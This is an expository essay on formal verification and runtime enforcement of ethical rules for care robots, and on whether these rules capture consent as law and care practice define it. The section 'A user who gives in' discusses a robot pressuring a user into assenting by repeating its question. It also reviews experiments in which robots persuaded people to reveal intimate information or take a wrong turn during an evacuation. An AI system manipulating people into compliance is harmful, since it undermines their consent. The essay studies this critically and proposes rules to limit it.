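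A coarser clock would greatly reduce the number of steps. The deadlines in the four printed rules are all multiples of 30 seconds, so a tock could represent 30 seconds instead of one second, and the longest deadline would take four steps instead of 120. Multiplying every deadline by eight would add no steps, because the tock could also be eight times longer. A ruleset that mixes short and long periods would still need many steps. For example, a two-hour wait would take 240 steps if the same ruleset had a 30-second deadline.

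### The 2026 tutorial

Ribeiro and colleagues returned to the dressing robot in their 2026 tutorial. The programme of FM 2026 (2026), a formal-methods conference in Tokyo, lists two 90-minute sessions on 18 May, with eight presenters from York, Toronto and Montreal, including developers of both the tock-CSP method and LEGOS-SLEEC.

The main change is a wider range of checks. The 2025 study looked only for conflicts and redundancies. "Well-formedness", as Kolyakov and colleagues use the term, also covers rules that are too restrictive and rules that fail to prevent a listed harm. This last check could expose the emergency problem in Rule 3 if someone listed the harm, such as a user who falls in an emergency and gets no call within a minute. Unless another rule required the call, the solver would then report a scenario in which the user doesn't assent, the robot doesn't call and Rule 3 is still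 satisfied.

The two methods' different semantics also matter more when a team combines them. Under LEGOS-SLEEC's semantics, the robot could call support during Rule 4's two-minute wait, so the tool would find no conflict with a call about a fall. The tock-CSP check forbids that call. If a team used LEGOS-SLEEC to approve the rules and FDR to check the design, the design could therefore fail for making a call that LEGOS-SLEEC allowed. Before changing the robot, the team would need to ask the people who wrote the rule whether they meant to delay help for someone who had fallen.

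## Can the rules be enforced while the robot is running?

A proof about a robot's design covers only the rules that existed when the engineers ran the check. Once the robot is working in a home or clinic, users change their minds, new patients arrive and managers rewrite emergency procedures. Calinescu and colleagues point out that developers may not learn a user's social or cultural preferences until the robot is in use. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) criticise earlier research on planning with norms for ignoring that norms change. Some researchers therefore do part of the checking while the robot is running, using software that watches the robot and changes its actions so that it obeys the rules.

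Many changes don't require a new check. For example, one rule forbids the rehabilitation robot from encouraging a tired patient who prefers to exercise in silence. The preference is a condition in the rule, and a model checker would consider both of its possible values. If a patient changes this preference or withdraws consent, that only moves the robot to another case in the proof. A new rule does require a new check, because no earlier check covered it.

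Researchers have not settled whether a user's preferences should be handled in the rules' conditions or by changing the rules themselves. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, hold that SLEEC rules express socially recognised norms, not individual preferences. Their longer paper on the rehabilitation robot also allows for rules customised to individual users. It seems better to keep preferences in the conditions wherever possible, because earlier checks then remain valid.

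### From a sensor reading to a change of task

De Sanctis and colleagues call their system SLEEC@run.time. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary software, which still plans exercises and meals, and intervenes when a rule applies:

1. The monitor collects sensor readings and turns them into conditions. A temperature of 26 degrees or more, for example, becomes "the room is too warm".
2. When a condition changes, the enforcer evaluates all the rules with the current values.
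3. The rules return obligations, which are actions the robot must carry out, along with any delay, deadline or fallback.
4. The executor translates the obligations into tasks, and the robot's own task manager runs them in place of whatever it had planned.

The rules take the form of an abstract state machine, a formal model that a computer can run as a program. Its state is a set of named values, and "if" statements determine how those values change at each step. A step clears the old obligations, evaluates every rule at once and marks the actions that the rules now require. Developers can analyse this model before deployment and then run the same model while the robot is working. They can also declare that two actions, such as opening and closing the door, exclude each other, and have a simulator called ASMETA try random inputs to look for a case where the rules require both.

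The robot can't always switch tasks immediately. It first has to reach a quiescent state, in which changing its behaviour is safe. A robot carrying a tray of food, for instance, might have to put it down before doing anything else.

De Sanctis and colleagues call the robot "ethics-respectful" when no rule applies and "ethics-critical" when one does. These labels can mislead, because a patient who is ready to start exercising triggers a rule about greetings, which makes the robot's state critical although nothing is wrong. The classification also assumes that the ruleset is complete. If the robot does something harmful that no rule covers, De Sanctis and colleagues call its state "ethics-disregarding", but the enforcer cannot detect it.

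### A request for a patient's data

Rule S3 applies at any time of day and controls who can obtain a patient's training or medical data. Put roughly as code, with shortened names, it reads:

```
if dataRequested and not (noConsent or notAuthorised)
   then ShareData
else if dataRequested and (noConsent or notAuthorised)
   then DoNotShare and ExplainWhy
```

Suppose a physiotherapist asks the robot for a patient's exercise results. The clinic has authorised the physiotherapist to see them, but the patient hasn't consented. The robot recognises the spoken request, and the monitor sets `dataRequested` and `noConsent` to true and `notAuthorised` to false. Because a condition has changed, the enforcer evaluates the rules. The lack of consent alone selects the second branch, even though the physiotherapist is authorised. The executor turns the result into tasks for the robot, which declines the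 request and explains that the patient has not agreed to share the data.

If the patient consents while the monitor still reports the request as open, the change sets off another evaluation, and the robot must now share the data. The reverse happens if the patient withdraws consent. Re-evaluation suits consent better than the York semantics, under which a later change of mind has no effect, but the monitor must keep its record of consent up to date. Calinescu and colleagues note that consent may need renewal only over days or weeks, while a robot makes decisions in fractions of a second, so engineers must decide how often to refresh each condition.

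A refusal is harder to enforce than an action. If the robot shows the wrong exercise for a tenth of a second, the enforcer can correct it, but nobody can take back medical data the robot has already sent. If the ordinary software can answer data requests by itself, the enforcer's override might arrive too late. Engineers could avoid this by letting the robot share data only when the enforcer returns `ShareData`.

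S3 also applies only when somebody asks. The rehabilitation robot sends routine notifications to staff, and S3 would not apply to one that contained a patient's glucose readings, whatever the patient had said about consent.

### What 750 correct answers prove

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the nine rules in 750 simulated cases. A program gave each condition a random value and worked out which obligations should follow. A second program passed the conditions to SLEEC@run.time as if they came from the robot's sensors, then recorded the response. All 750 responses matched the expected ones.

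This is good evidence that the software evaluates the rules as intended. The paper also concludes that the system enforces ethical principles effectively, but the test can't establish that, because the expected answers came from the rules themselves, interpreted with the logic of Troquard and colleagues. If a rule is wrong, the expected answer is wrong too, and the robot passes by giving it. For instance, under rule S2, the expected answer for the patient with the sore shoulder is to show the next exercise.

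Rule S1, which governs the start of a training session, appears to have a worse fault. Some patients want the door closed for privacy. If the room is too warm, the robot is supposed to ask such a patient for permission to keep the door open. But the rule's last defeater, as printed, tells the robot to do nothing if it has not asked for permission:

| Has the robot asked yet? | S1 as printed | Apparent intention |
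|---|---|---|
| No | Do nothing | Ask for permission |
| Yes | Ask for permission | Don't ask again; act on the answer |

The robot therefore never asks for the first time. Two companion rules deal with the patient's answer, but both require the robot to have asked already, so the session never starts. The word "not" may be an error only in the printed table. If the program has the same error, the 750 tests would not reveal it, since "do nothing" would be the expected answer.

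Interviews with experts didn't remove the fault either. De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academics who had published on SLEEC methods, and three suggested changes to S1, including to its last defeater. The academics were well placed to judge whether the rules followed the format, but a nurse who imagined using the robot on a hot afternoon might have been more likely to ask what the robot would do next.

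The random cases are also only a sample. The nine rules have 23 clauses, counting each default and each defeater. If each clause depended on its own yes-or-no condition, there would be more than eight million combinations. In 750 cases, the test probably reached most branches of each rule, but it could easily have missed an unusual interaction between several rules.

### The delay

An obligation reached the robot 76.1 milliseconds after a simulated change of condition on average, and 104 milliseconds after at most. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds. Most of the rest was spent passing messages between programs and between the computer and the robot.

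The measured tenth of a second is negligible compared with the five minutes that one rule allows for waking a sleeping patient. However, the measurement leaves out the slower parts of a real response, when the robot recognises what someone said and puts down its tray.

The rules also ran on a powerful workstation, not on the small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot 4, connected to it by Wi-Fi. De Sanctis and colleagues nevertheless call this a worst-case setup because the robot has a weak processor. A home user is unlikely to own a workstation, and if the connection failed, the robot would presumably carry on without the rules unless its ordinary software stopped it. The researchers ran a further 250 cases on a 2020 laptop and report an average delay of 0.113 milliseconds. They presumably mean 0.113 seconds, since evaluating the rules alone took more than a millisecond on the workstation.

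Tests on 110 artificial rulesets, with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, showed that evaluation time grows roughly with the square of the total number of clauses. The estimated exponent was 2.07, so doubling the number of clauses multiplies the time by about 4.2. For 40 rules with two clauses each, which is close to the largest real rulesets, evaluation took only about 15 milliseconds. This growth would matter for a ruleset with many hundreds of clauses, or for a robot with a much slower onboard computer.

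In *Towards Efficient Norm-Aware Robots' Decision Making Using Datalog* (2024), Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard had already looked for a method suited to small onboard computers. They translated SLEEC rules into Datalog, a simple logic language that databases can process efficiently, and used it to compute a care-home assistant's obligations. They found the method scaled well, so it is an obvious alternative if the state machine proves too slow.

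Evaluating rules while the robot is running takes far less computation than proving a property of its design, because the enforcer checks one combination of conditions at a time rather than every sequence of events that a model allows.

### The demonstration on ARI

De Sanctis and colleagues also connected SLEEC@run.time to a real ARI humanoid and tested rule S2 on it. ARI displayed an exercise and, in another situation, asked the user whether to rest, stop or continue. The trial shows the software can control a commercial robot, but it didn't test the rule about consent to data sharing or any of the other seven.

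The ARI prototype also ignores time limits, so the demonstration couldn't have tested the minute's rest in S2. The mealtime rule depends even more on timing, because without a timer the robot never alerts a nurse if it fails to wake the patient, who could then sleep through the meal.

### Changing the task instead of replacing it

Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, build the rules into the robot's tasks. A programmer writes a default version of a task and another version for each "unless" clause. The software tracks which clause is active as circumstances change, and when a rule's trigger occurs, the robot runs the matching version.

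For the curtain rule, one version of the task opens the curtains, another refuses and explains why, and a third warns the user before opening them. The robot chooses a version before it starts, so there is no unsuitable task to interrupt. This would help with S3, where an interruption may come too late. However, adding a clause means writing a new version of the task, which is slower than uploading a revised ruleset. *Operationalising Normative Rules in Autonomous Robotic Systems through Context-Oriented Programming* (2026) extends this approach with two reusable software libraries and an evaluation in assistive-robot scenarios.

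A robot may need to change a whole plan, not just one task. If a user doesn't want the robot in the kitchen while guests are there, the robot can satisfy the user by staying out, but then it won't fetch the ingredients. It would do better to fetch them before the guests arrive. Calinescu and colleagues cite *Norm-aware workflow adaptation for autonomous agents* (2025), by Partis and others, as a step towards robots that adapt their behaviour to norms they encounter in use. They add that such a robot must first perceive these norms, and that preserving the guarantees from the design stage as its behaviour changes is still an open problem. De Sanctis and colleagues also leave the connection between obligations and planning to future work.

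Negotiation is another option when norms or preferences conflict. De Sanctis and colleagues suggest that a future version could let the user negotiate an obligation with the robot. In *RobEthiChor*, Filippone, Scoccia and Inverardi (2026) tested negotiation between pairs of real robots that needed the same resource. The robots bargained on ethical grounds and reached agreement in more than 73% of scenarios, in 0.67 seconds on average. A care robot would still need a rule for the remaining cases, particularly if two people were waiting for help and one was in pain.

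### What each kind of check guarantees

A design-time proof, such as the one Getir Yaman and colleagues attempted for the dressing robot, covers every behaviour of a model before anyone depends on the robot, but it assumes that the model matches the robot and that the rules stay the same. Runtime enforcement needs no complete model of the robot and can apply new rules as soon as someone uploads them. But it assumes that the conditions are correct, the enforcer keeps running and the robot carries out its obligations in time.

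| Problem | Design-time proof | Runtime enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The robot finishes a task before it responds to a fall | Finds the fault if the model includes the task | Can interrupt the task once it is safe to stop |
| Someone adds a rule after installation | Needs a new check | Applies the rule once it is uploaded |
| The program differs from the verified model | Misses the difference | Can correct some of its effects |
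| The robot mishears "no" as "yes" | Doesn't detect the error | Doesn't detect the error |
| Nobody wrote a rule that was needed | Doesn't supply the rule | Doesn't supply the rule |

Another weakness of enforcement is that the enforcer reacts to current conditions and doesn't look ahead. After a smoke alarm, it could return the obligation "call within two minutes" and let ALMI choose when. If ALMI waits, and the user then falls and refuses a call, the robot can be unable to obey both the fire rule and the revised fall rule, which still conflict. A model checker searches sequences of events, so it can find this problem in advance.

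Checking the rules for conflicts beforehand is therefore even more important if a machine will enforce them. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* gives an example in which consent changes during use. A health-monitoring system is tracking a patient's vital signs outdoors, and one rule requires it to continue once it has started. The patient then switches to a consent profile that allows only partial tracking, and another rule forbids the system to continue, so the controller gets stuck. LEGOS-SLEEC found this conflict from the rules alone, so the developers could repair it before it affected a patient.

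The simplest way to combine the two approaches is to verify a ruleset and then enforce it. In the SLEEC@run.time process, for example, developers analyse the state machine before uploading it and repeat the analysis for each revision. Conflict checks with LEGOS-SLEEC are quick, so there is little reason to skip them when a clinic changes a rule. However, the analysis covers only the rules, not the robot that carries them out. A stronger combination would model the robot's software and the enforcer together, including the delay between them, and prove that the combined system obeys the rules.

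Some researchers are also trying to produce guarantees while a system is running. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2026) covers systems that face situations their designers didn't plan for. The method extends a probabilistic model of the system to include the new situation and calculates guarantees for the adapted behaviour. The results are preliminary and don't concern care norms, but a similar method might one day let a robot check a change of plan before acting on it.

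### A guardrail that forgets the unconscious user

Verifying the rules is of little use if the enforcement software implements different ones. For ALMI, Calinescu and colleagues propose runtime guardrails, which are checks that restrict what the robot can do. They say the guardrail for the revised fall rule, R3', prevents an emergency call unless the user assents or a more urgent trigger, such as a smoke alarm, applies.

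That is not what R3' requires. The point of the revision was to limit the ban on calling to users who are responsive, and the description leaves this condition out. It also omits the one-minute limit on the ban:

| State of the user, with no smoke alarm | R3' | Guardrail as described |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | Must call within 4 minutes | Call allowed |
| Responds but does not agree | No call for 1 minute, then a call is allowed | Call blocked, with no stated end |
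| Does not respond | Must call within 4 minutes | **Call blocked, with no stated end** |

An unconscious user would be worse off with this guardrail than under the original rule, whose ban ended after four minutes. In the first row, R3' requires a call, but a guardrail that only blocks actions can't make the robot place one, so something else has to enforce that requirement.

The paper's one-sentence explanation of the guardrail leaves out parts that a working version might include. A programmer who relied on that explanation would reintroduce the fault the paper had just fixed.

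Engineers could catch the mistake by adding the guardrail to the design model and checking the result against R3'. FDR would produce a counterexample in which the user falls and doesn't respond, and more than four minutes pass without a call. Engineers could also generate the guardrail from the verified rule instead of restating it by hand.

Automatic translation works only if the rule means the same thing in both tools, and the York tools and SLEEC@run.time differ on stacked defeaters (successive "unless" clauses). *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* uses the York group's rule for when a firefighting drone must sound an alarm. At 40 degrees with nobody nearby, the York semantics requires no alarm, but the translated program sounds one.

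## Do the rules capture consent and autonomy as law and care practice understand them?

In the conflict checks, the design checks and the runtime enforcer, the user has agreed if `humanAssents` is true. Lawyers and care staff apply a stricter standard, because people can say yes without having consented. A robot could therefore hear the user correctly, obey its rules and still act without valid consent.

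For consent to be valid, the person must have information about what is proposed, understand it, have the mental capacity to decide, choose freely, and be able to withdraw later.

| Part of valid consent | What has to be true | What `humanAssents` records |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The user knows what the robot will do and what may follow from a yes or a no | Nothing |
| Understanding | The user has grasped this information | Nothing |
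| Capacity | The user can use the information to reach a decision | Only that the user gave an answer |
| Voluntariness | The answer isn't the result of pressure | Nothing |
| Withdrawal | The user can change the answer, and the change takes effect | The answer at one moment |

A ruleset can cover more of what consent involves than a single measure does, because rules can also govern what the robot does before and after the user answers. One rule could require the robot to explain what a support call involves before it asks, and another could make it stop when the user objects. A model checker can verify both, since explaining and stopping are events in the robot's design. It cannot verify that the user understood the explanation, because no event in the design can establish that. ALMI's revised fall rule, R3', requires neither step, so the robot may ask "Shall I call?" without saying who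 would come.

### Capacity under the Mental Capacity Act

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs decisions by and for people who may be unable to decide for themselves. Everyone must assume that a person has capacity unless it is shown otherwise. They must also take all practicable steps to help the person decide, and they cannot infer a lack of capacity from an unwise decision alone. Anyone who acts for a person without capacity must act in that person's best interests and consider whether a less restrictive option would serve the same purpose.

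Section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out four abilities: to understand the relevant information, to retain it, to use or weigh it, and to communicate a decision. Someone who lacks any of them because of an impairment of the mind or brain is unable to make the decision. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. `humanAssents` covers only part of the fourth ability, because the Act accepts communication by sign language or any other means, while ALMI listens for speech.

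Capacity also depends on the decision and the moment, as Derby City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains. The same person may be able to choose a cardigan but not to judge the risk of refusing an ambulance, or may manage both in the morning and neither in the evening. A `hasCapacity` setting entered at installation would therefore be wrong in principle. So would one derived automatically from a dementia diagnosis, because section 2 of the Act doesn't allow anyone to infer a lack of capacity merely from a person's age, appearance or condition.

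The presumption of capacity suits the SLEEC language surprisingly well, because it has the same structure as a default with a defeater:

```
when WashRefused then LeaveUser within 1 minute
   unless incapacityEstablished then FetchCarer within 5 minutes
```

By default, the robot treats the user as entitled to refuse. A person would have to set `incapacityEstablished` for this decision at this time, after finding that the user more likely than not lacks capacity.

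Best interests are much harder to write as a rule. Howes Percival's *When Protection Becomes Restriction* (2026) lists what an attorney (someone appointed in advance to decide on a person's behalf) has to consider: the person's past and present wishes, anything relevant they wrote while they had capacity, their beliefs and values, and the views of people who care for them. The list gives no weights, and the right balance differs from person to person. The checking tools treat event names as labels, so proving that a robot always performs an event called `ActInBestInterests` would not show that it acts in anyone's best interests. A rule can still usefully require the robot to fetch, within a set time, the person who has to weigh these considerations.

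### A lower standard for confinement

In June 2026, the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled Cheshire West, its 2014 decision on when care arrangements deprive someone of their liberty (*A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*). Under Cheshire West, anyone under continuous supervision and control who was not free to leave had lost their liberty, and lawyers understood the decision to mean that a person without capacity could not consent to this. Judges must now weigh many factors, and a person who lacks capacity can still give "valid consent" to confinement. This change might seem to bring the law closer to `humanAssents`.

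Under the new threshold, the person needs only a basic understanding of their living circumstances and some way of showing that they accept them, according to the summary in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026). Tacit agreement can be enough, but consent must not be inferred if there is serious doubt about the person's attitude.

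Solicitors Journal's *AGNI and the end of the acid test* gives the example of an 84-year-old woman with advanced dementia who lives behind a keypad door and goes out only with staff. She can't decide where to live, but she calls the home "my place" and has never tried to leave. Her contentment had no legal weight before June 2026, but now it has a great deal. If a robot in that home watched her around the clock or turned her away from the door, a judge might treat that as part of her care arrangements and ask whether she minded.

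However, the ruling would not help the developers if the same robot dressed her each morning. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates care providers in England, notes that this definition of valid consent does not apply to care and treatment, for which the Mental Capacity Act's requirements have not changed (CQC, 2026). A contented resident may therefore have consented to living in the home but not to being dressed by a robot.

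Judges have also disagreed about how far a person's contentment shows valid consent. Weightmans' *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026) describes a 15-year-old boy whose school physically restrained him every nine or ten days on average. The judge held that he could validly consent to living there because he was generally happy. A few weeks later, another judge suggested that a 25-year-old man could not have given valid consent without understanding the nature of his arrangements. Mills & Reeve's *An Important Post-AGNI Decision* (2026) reports a similar case, in which the court thought that BM, a 16-year-old, was content but didn't understand the restrictions well enough to consent.

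Three disability charities called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. The government has promised more guidance but, as Mondaq's *The Government's AGNI Response* notes, has announced no plans to change the legislation.

### An agreement that changes within an hour

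Suppose a woman with dementia tells a dressing robot at 9:00 that she would like help. At 9:20 she pushes the sleeve away, and at 9:50 she asks crossly why nobody has dressed her. `humanAssents` has gone from true to false and back to true.

These changes don't show that she lacks capacity. People with good memories also change their minds about getting dressed, and under section 3 a person who can retain the information only briefly may still be able to decide. If she had capacity each time, the robot should follow her latest answer. If she had lost capacity by 9:20, a carer would have to decide in her best interests, and her pushing the sleeve away would still be evidence of what she wanted.

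The robot can't tell which of these is true, but at 9:20 it hardly needs to, because stopping is right in both cases if it can stop safely. Waiting half an hour to dress someone in a warm room does little harm. Her request at 9:50 is more difficult. If there is real doubt about her capacity, her yes alone can't authorise the robot to dress her, though a carer who knows her might well decide that she wants to get dressed.

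The York semantics would get the easy part wrong, because a rule triggered by the start of dressing would read her answer only once, at 9:00. An objection needs to be an event of its own:

```
when UserObjects then StopDressing within 5 seconds
```

`UserObjects` must cover more than the word "no". The Department of Health and Social Care counts pushing staff away during care as a sign of objection in its guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026). It also warns that compliance is not automatically consent.

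The guidance tells care staff to refer a person who fluctuates between contentment and objection to the local authority or a court. In one of the cases that Weightmans discuss, a judge drew no conclusion about a young woman's consent because she had said different things to different people at different times. Both concern where someone lives, and going to court is impractical for everyday choices such as whether to wear a cardigan. But for these choices too, contradictory answers are a reason to involve a person who knows the resident. A rule could make the robot fetch a carer after, say, the resident's third change of mind in an hour. Without such a rule, the robot could keep trying until she agreed.

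### A refusal after a fall

Suppose a man slips in his kitchen. The robot asks whether to call emergency support, and he replies, "No. Leave me alone, I'll get up in a minute." He is responsive and does not assent, so R3' forbids the call for one minute. After that, the rule no longer forbids it, even though he refused.

A robot that calls 61 seconds after every refusal and one that never calls against the user's wishes would both conform to R3', so the man can't learn from a proof of conformance which one he has. The rule protects his decision for less time than he may need to get to his knees, although Calinescu and colleagues present it as putting respect for autonomy into practice.

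In law, a refusal by someone with capacity doesn't expire. A man with a sore hip may be unwise to stay on the floor, but that alone doesn't entitle anyone to overrule him. However, he may have hit his head, and the Act covers temporary as well as permanent impairments. R3' tests only whether he responds, which shows that he is conscious but not that he can weigh the risks.

| State of the user | R3' | Mental Capacity Act |
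|---|---|---|
| Refuses and has capacity | No call for 1 minute, then the robot may call | The refusal stands until he changes it |
| Refuses but lacks capacity for this decision | No call for 1 minute, then the robot may call | Someone decides in his best interests, taking his refusal into account |
| Can't respond | Call within 4 minutes | Someone decides in his best interests, which almost certainly means calling |

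The best defence of R3' is that a phone call isn't medical treatment. It brings in someone who can talk to the man and judge his state far better than the robot can, and the man can still send the paramedics away. But if this is the rule's purpose, it should require the call after a minute instead of leaving the decision to the robot's designer. The call would also bring strangers to the man's door after he had told the robot not to send for them.

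Making the ban longer would create another problem, because an eight-hour ban would also stop the robot from calling if the man fainted or changed his mind after ten minutes. A better solution is to renew a short ban for as long as he keeps refusing. This needs an event, here called `FallCheck`, that occurs 30 seconds after a fall and then every minute while someone is on the floor:

```
when FallCheck and (userOnFloor and (not calledSinceFall))
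then CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute
   unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive)
   then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute
   unless smokeAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute
```

Each check takes fresh readings. If the man keeps refusing, the ban continues, but if he faints or changes his mind, the robot must call within two minutes. The last line lets a fire override his refusal. The design would have to run each check before considering a call, because the old ban ends just as the new one begins. It would also need another rule that makes the robot ask him in the first 30 seconds.

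Even this rule leaves a confused man on the floor for as long as he refuses help. The user could discuss with a nurse in advance what the robot should do if he falls and says no. He might choose to have it ring his daughter after ten minutes. The robot could store his choice as a measure, and a written record of it would count under the Act if someone later had to decide in his best interests. A choice made with time to think and someone to explain the risks is much closer to valid consent than what he says just after a fall.

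### A user who gives in

The robot must not get fresh readings of `humanAssents` by asking the man the same question every minute. After the sixth time, he may say "Oh, all right" just to make it stop. `humanAssents` would then become true, and the robot would apply every rule that depends on it as if he had agreed.

English law doesn't take such an answer at face value. In *Re T* (1992), a pregnant woman had refused a blood transfusion after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. Lord Donaldson said that a court must consider whether a patient really means what they say or is only saying it "for a quiet life". The same doubt can arise when a patient agrees to something. The Department of Health and Social Care, in its guidance on confinement, also tells staff to look out for fear of the consequences, perceived pressure and the feeling of being a burden. A patient who knows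 that the robot reports to the nurses could easily feel all of these.

Robots may be unusually good at getting people to comply. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which a robot that adapted its script to people's cultural background got them to help it for nearly 30% longer. Other robots persuaded people to reveal intimate information, pour orange juice over a plant or take a wrong turn during an evacuation. People can also comply more with a robot in the room than with a character on a screen. Berzuk and colleagues argue that these reactions may have a biological basis, so people could know exactly how a robot influences them and still be unable to resist. If so, better information would not be enough to make consent valid.

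None of these examples involves a care robot that repeats a request, so how quickly users would give in is unknown. Some of the published rules still allow a good deal of pressure. The medicine rules let a user refuse a vitamin tablet ten times before the robot involves anyone else. In the rehabilitation ruleset of De Sanctis and colleagues, rule S2a makes the robot encourage a patient who complains of being tired, unless the patient has said they prefer to exercise in silence. A human physiotherapist would probably encourage a tired patient too, but "I'm tired" can also be a polite way of asking to stop, and S2a doesn't limit how often the robot may encourage the patient. Rule S2 protects the patient better, because one of its defeaters makes the robot ask what the patient wants if it has already encouraged them.

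Pressure from repeated requests is easy to limit with a rule, because asking is something the robot does:

```
when AssentRefused then not AskForAssent within 2 hours
```

A model checker could prove that a design obeys this rule, but it could not prove that the robot's voice and manner put no pressure on the user. Two hours would be too long for some decisions, and a user with a poor memory may be glad of a second offer. The Act's duty to help people decide may even require one if the first explanation was too complicated. The rule could therefore let the robot explain the matter again in simpler words but forbid it to repeat the same question.

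### Consent to the use of data

A person who agrees to a robot's help has not agreed to let it use their personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets separate conditions for consent to data use, which *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) summarises. This consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person can withdraw it at any time. Health data receive extra protection. A patient may therefore let a robot count their exercises but object to its sending their heart rate to anyone.

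The GDPR allows the use of health data without consent in some cases, including when it is necessary to protect the vital interests of someone who is physically or legally incapable of consenting. This covers a robot that tells an ambulance crew about an unconscious user. If the man on the kitchen floor is able to decide and has refused, the robot's operator would need another legal basis for passing on his details.

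De Sanctis and colleagues at first linked the ban on sharing data in the rehabilitation robot's rule S3 to the principle of autonomy, because the ban depends on the patient's consent. One of the four experts they interviewed objected that the ban reflects a legal requirement and does not promote autonomy. Two others thought it preserved autonomy. The team sided with the objector, so the published table links the ban to privacy and transparency but not autonomy. The fourth expert pointed out that the rule affects two people, the patient and the person asking, and the team now states which of them each principle concerns.

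A rule's label doesn't change how the robot behaves, but it matters when somebody revises the rule. If S3 only states the law, a clinic could drop the consent requirement wherever the law provides another basis for sharing. If S3 protects autonomy, the clinic would need a better reason than another legal basis to drop the requirement.

The two experts who saw autonomy in the rule have the stronger case. S3 can't simply be a statement of data protection law, because it is stricter than the law in one way and looser in another. It is stricter because it would stop the robot from giving an authorised doctor an unconscious patient's glucose readings if the patient had never consented to sharing them, although the law could allow this. It is looser because it has a single condition for consent, whereas the law requires consent to be specific. A patient may be happy for the physiotherapist to see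 their exercise results but not their medical history. A legal requirement can also exist to protect autonomy, so the objector's point doesn't rule out the two experts' view.

### Consent passed between robots

Consent becomes harder to track when the robot that asked is not the one that acts. Haklidir calls this consent chain degradation. In his main example, a patient agrees to "daily care assistance" from a nursing robot. The nursing robot asks a pharmacy robot to deliver medicine, and the pharmacy robot asks a bedside robot to administer it. Three hours later, the bedside robot is ready to give the patient the drug but has no information about what the patient said or under what conditions.

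Haklidir proposes replacing a simple yes with a record of who consented, to which actions, in which places, for how long, with what exclusions, and whether the robot may pass the permission on. The robot may not pass it on unless the person decides otherwise. This record comes much closer to specific consent than `humanAssents` does, and software could check it at each handover.

His system also calculates a risk score between 0 and 1 and asks the patient again if the score exceeds a threshold, which is 0.45 in the example:

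| Factor | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| How irreversible the action is | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| Time since consent (3 of a maximum 8 hours) | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| Length of the chain (3 of a maximum 5) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.120 |
| Vagueness of the original consent | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.060 |
| **Total** | | | **0.495** |

The score is above the threshold, so the robot asks. If the medicine had arrived after one hour instead of three, the total would have been 0.445 and the robot could have gone ahead without asking, even though the patient hadn't agreed to take a drug in either case. The consent record is a better guide, because medicine isn't among the actions the patient agreed to. The chain should have stopped at its first handover unless the patient had also allowed the nursing robot to pass on the permission.

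A score might still help with vague permissions such as "keep the house tidy", where nobody can list every action in advance. Haklidir's system always asks before an irreversible action, such as throwing away someone's belongings, which is a firmer safeguard against the worst mistakes. He hasn't tested the system, and he notes that the weights and threshold need empirical work. He also finds that none of the four EU laws he examined, including the GDPR and the AI Act, deals with consent passed from one robot to another.

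### The objection from care ethics

All these repairs assume that better rules would bring a robot closer to good care, which many care ethicists would question. In *Caring* (1984), Nel Noddings describes care as a relation between two people. The carer gives the other person her full attention and acts out of regard for them rather than by a fixed rule, so what she does varies with the person and the situation. The relation is complete only when the person receiving care responds to it.

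Joan Tronto, in *Moral Boundaries* (1993), names four elements of good care: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. Attentiveness means noticing a need, which has to happen before anyone can apply a rule about it. Responsiveness means paying attention to how the person receives the care and watching for ways a carer could abuse that person's dependence.

Annemarie Mol's version of the objection is the closest to consent. *The Logic of Care* (2008), her study of people with diabetes in the Netherlands, contrasts a logic of choice, in which a patient receives information and makes a decision at a particular moment, with a logic of care, in which patients, professionals and devices keep adjusting to one another as the disease and the patient's life change. On this view, `humanAssents` is flawed because it treats consent as a decision made at one moment, and recording that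 decision in more detail would not fix it. When the woman with dementia pushes the sleeve away, a good carer might warm the gown, talk about the woman's sister for a while and try the other arm. A record of whether she "consented" at 9:20 would describe that exchange poorly.

Researchers who write SLEEC rules accept part of this. Townsend and colleagues hold that applying principles "is never mechanical" and always takes judgement. They don't expect to build empathy into a machine, but they want the people who design the robot and write its rules to have it. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for every conceivable circumstance.

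Their work also suggests the reply that people can inspect, contest and revise an explicit rule. Anyone who reads R3' can see that it protects a refusal for one minute, and can argue for a different length. Nobody could do this if the robot's treatment of refusals were hidden in its program or in a trained model. Writing rules can also show that a robot should not exist. Calinescu and colleagues count cancellation as a good outcome if the stakeholders can't agree, if the robot would need abilities that nobody can build or afford, or if removing its objectionable abilities would leave it useless.

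The objection is convincing as an account of care, and no ruleset in this field comes close to what Noddings or Tronto describe, but it is less convincing as an argument against writing rules for robots. A robot without SLEEC rules would not be more attentive, and its designers would still have decided how it treats a refusal, but that decision would be less visible. Mol treats devices such as blood sugar meters as part of care, so her argument allows for a robot that works alongside people who can do the adjusting, although it argues against one that replaces them.

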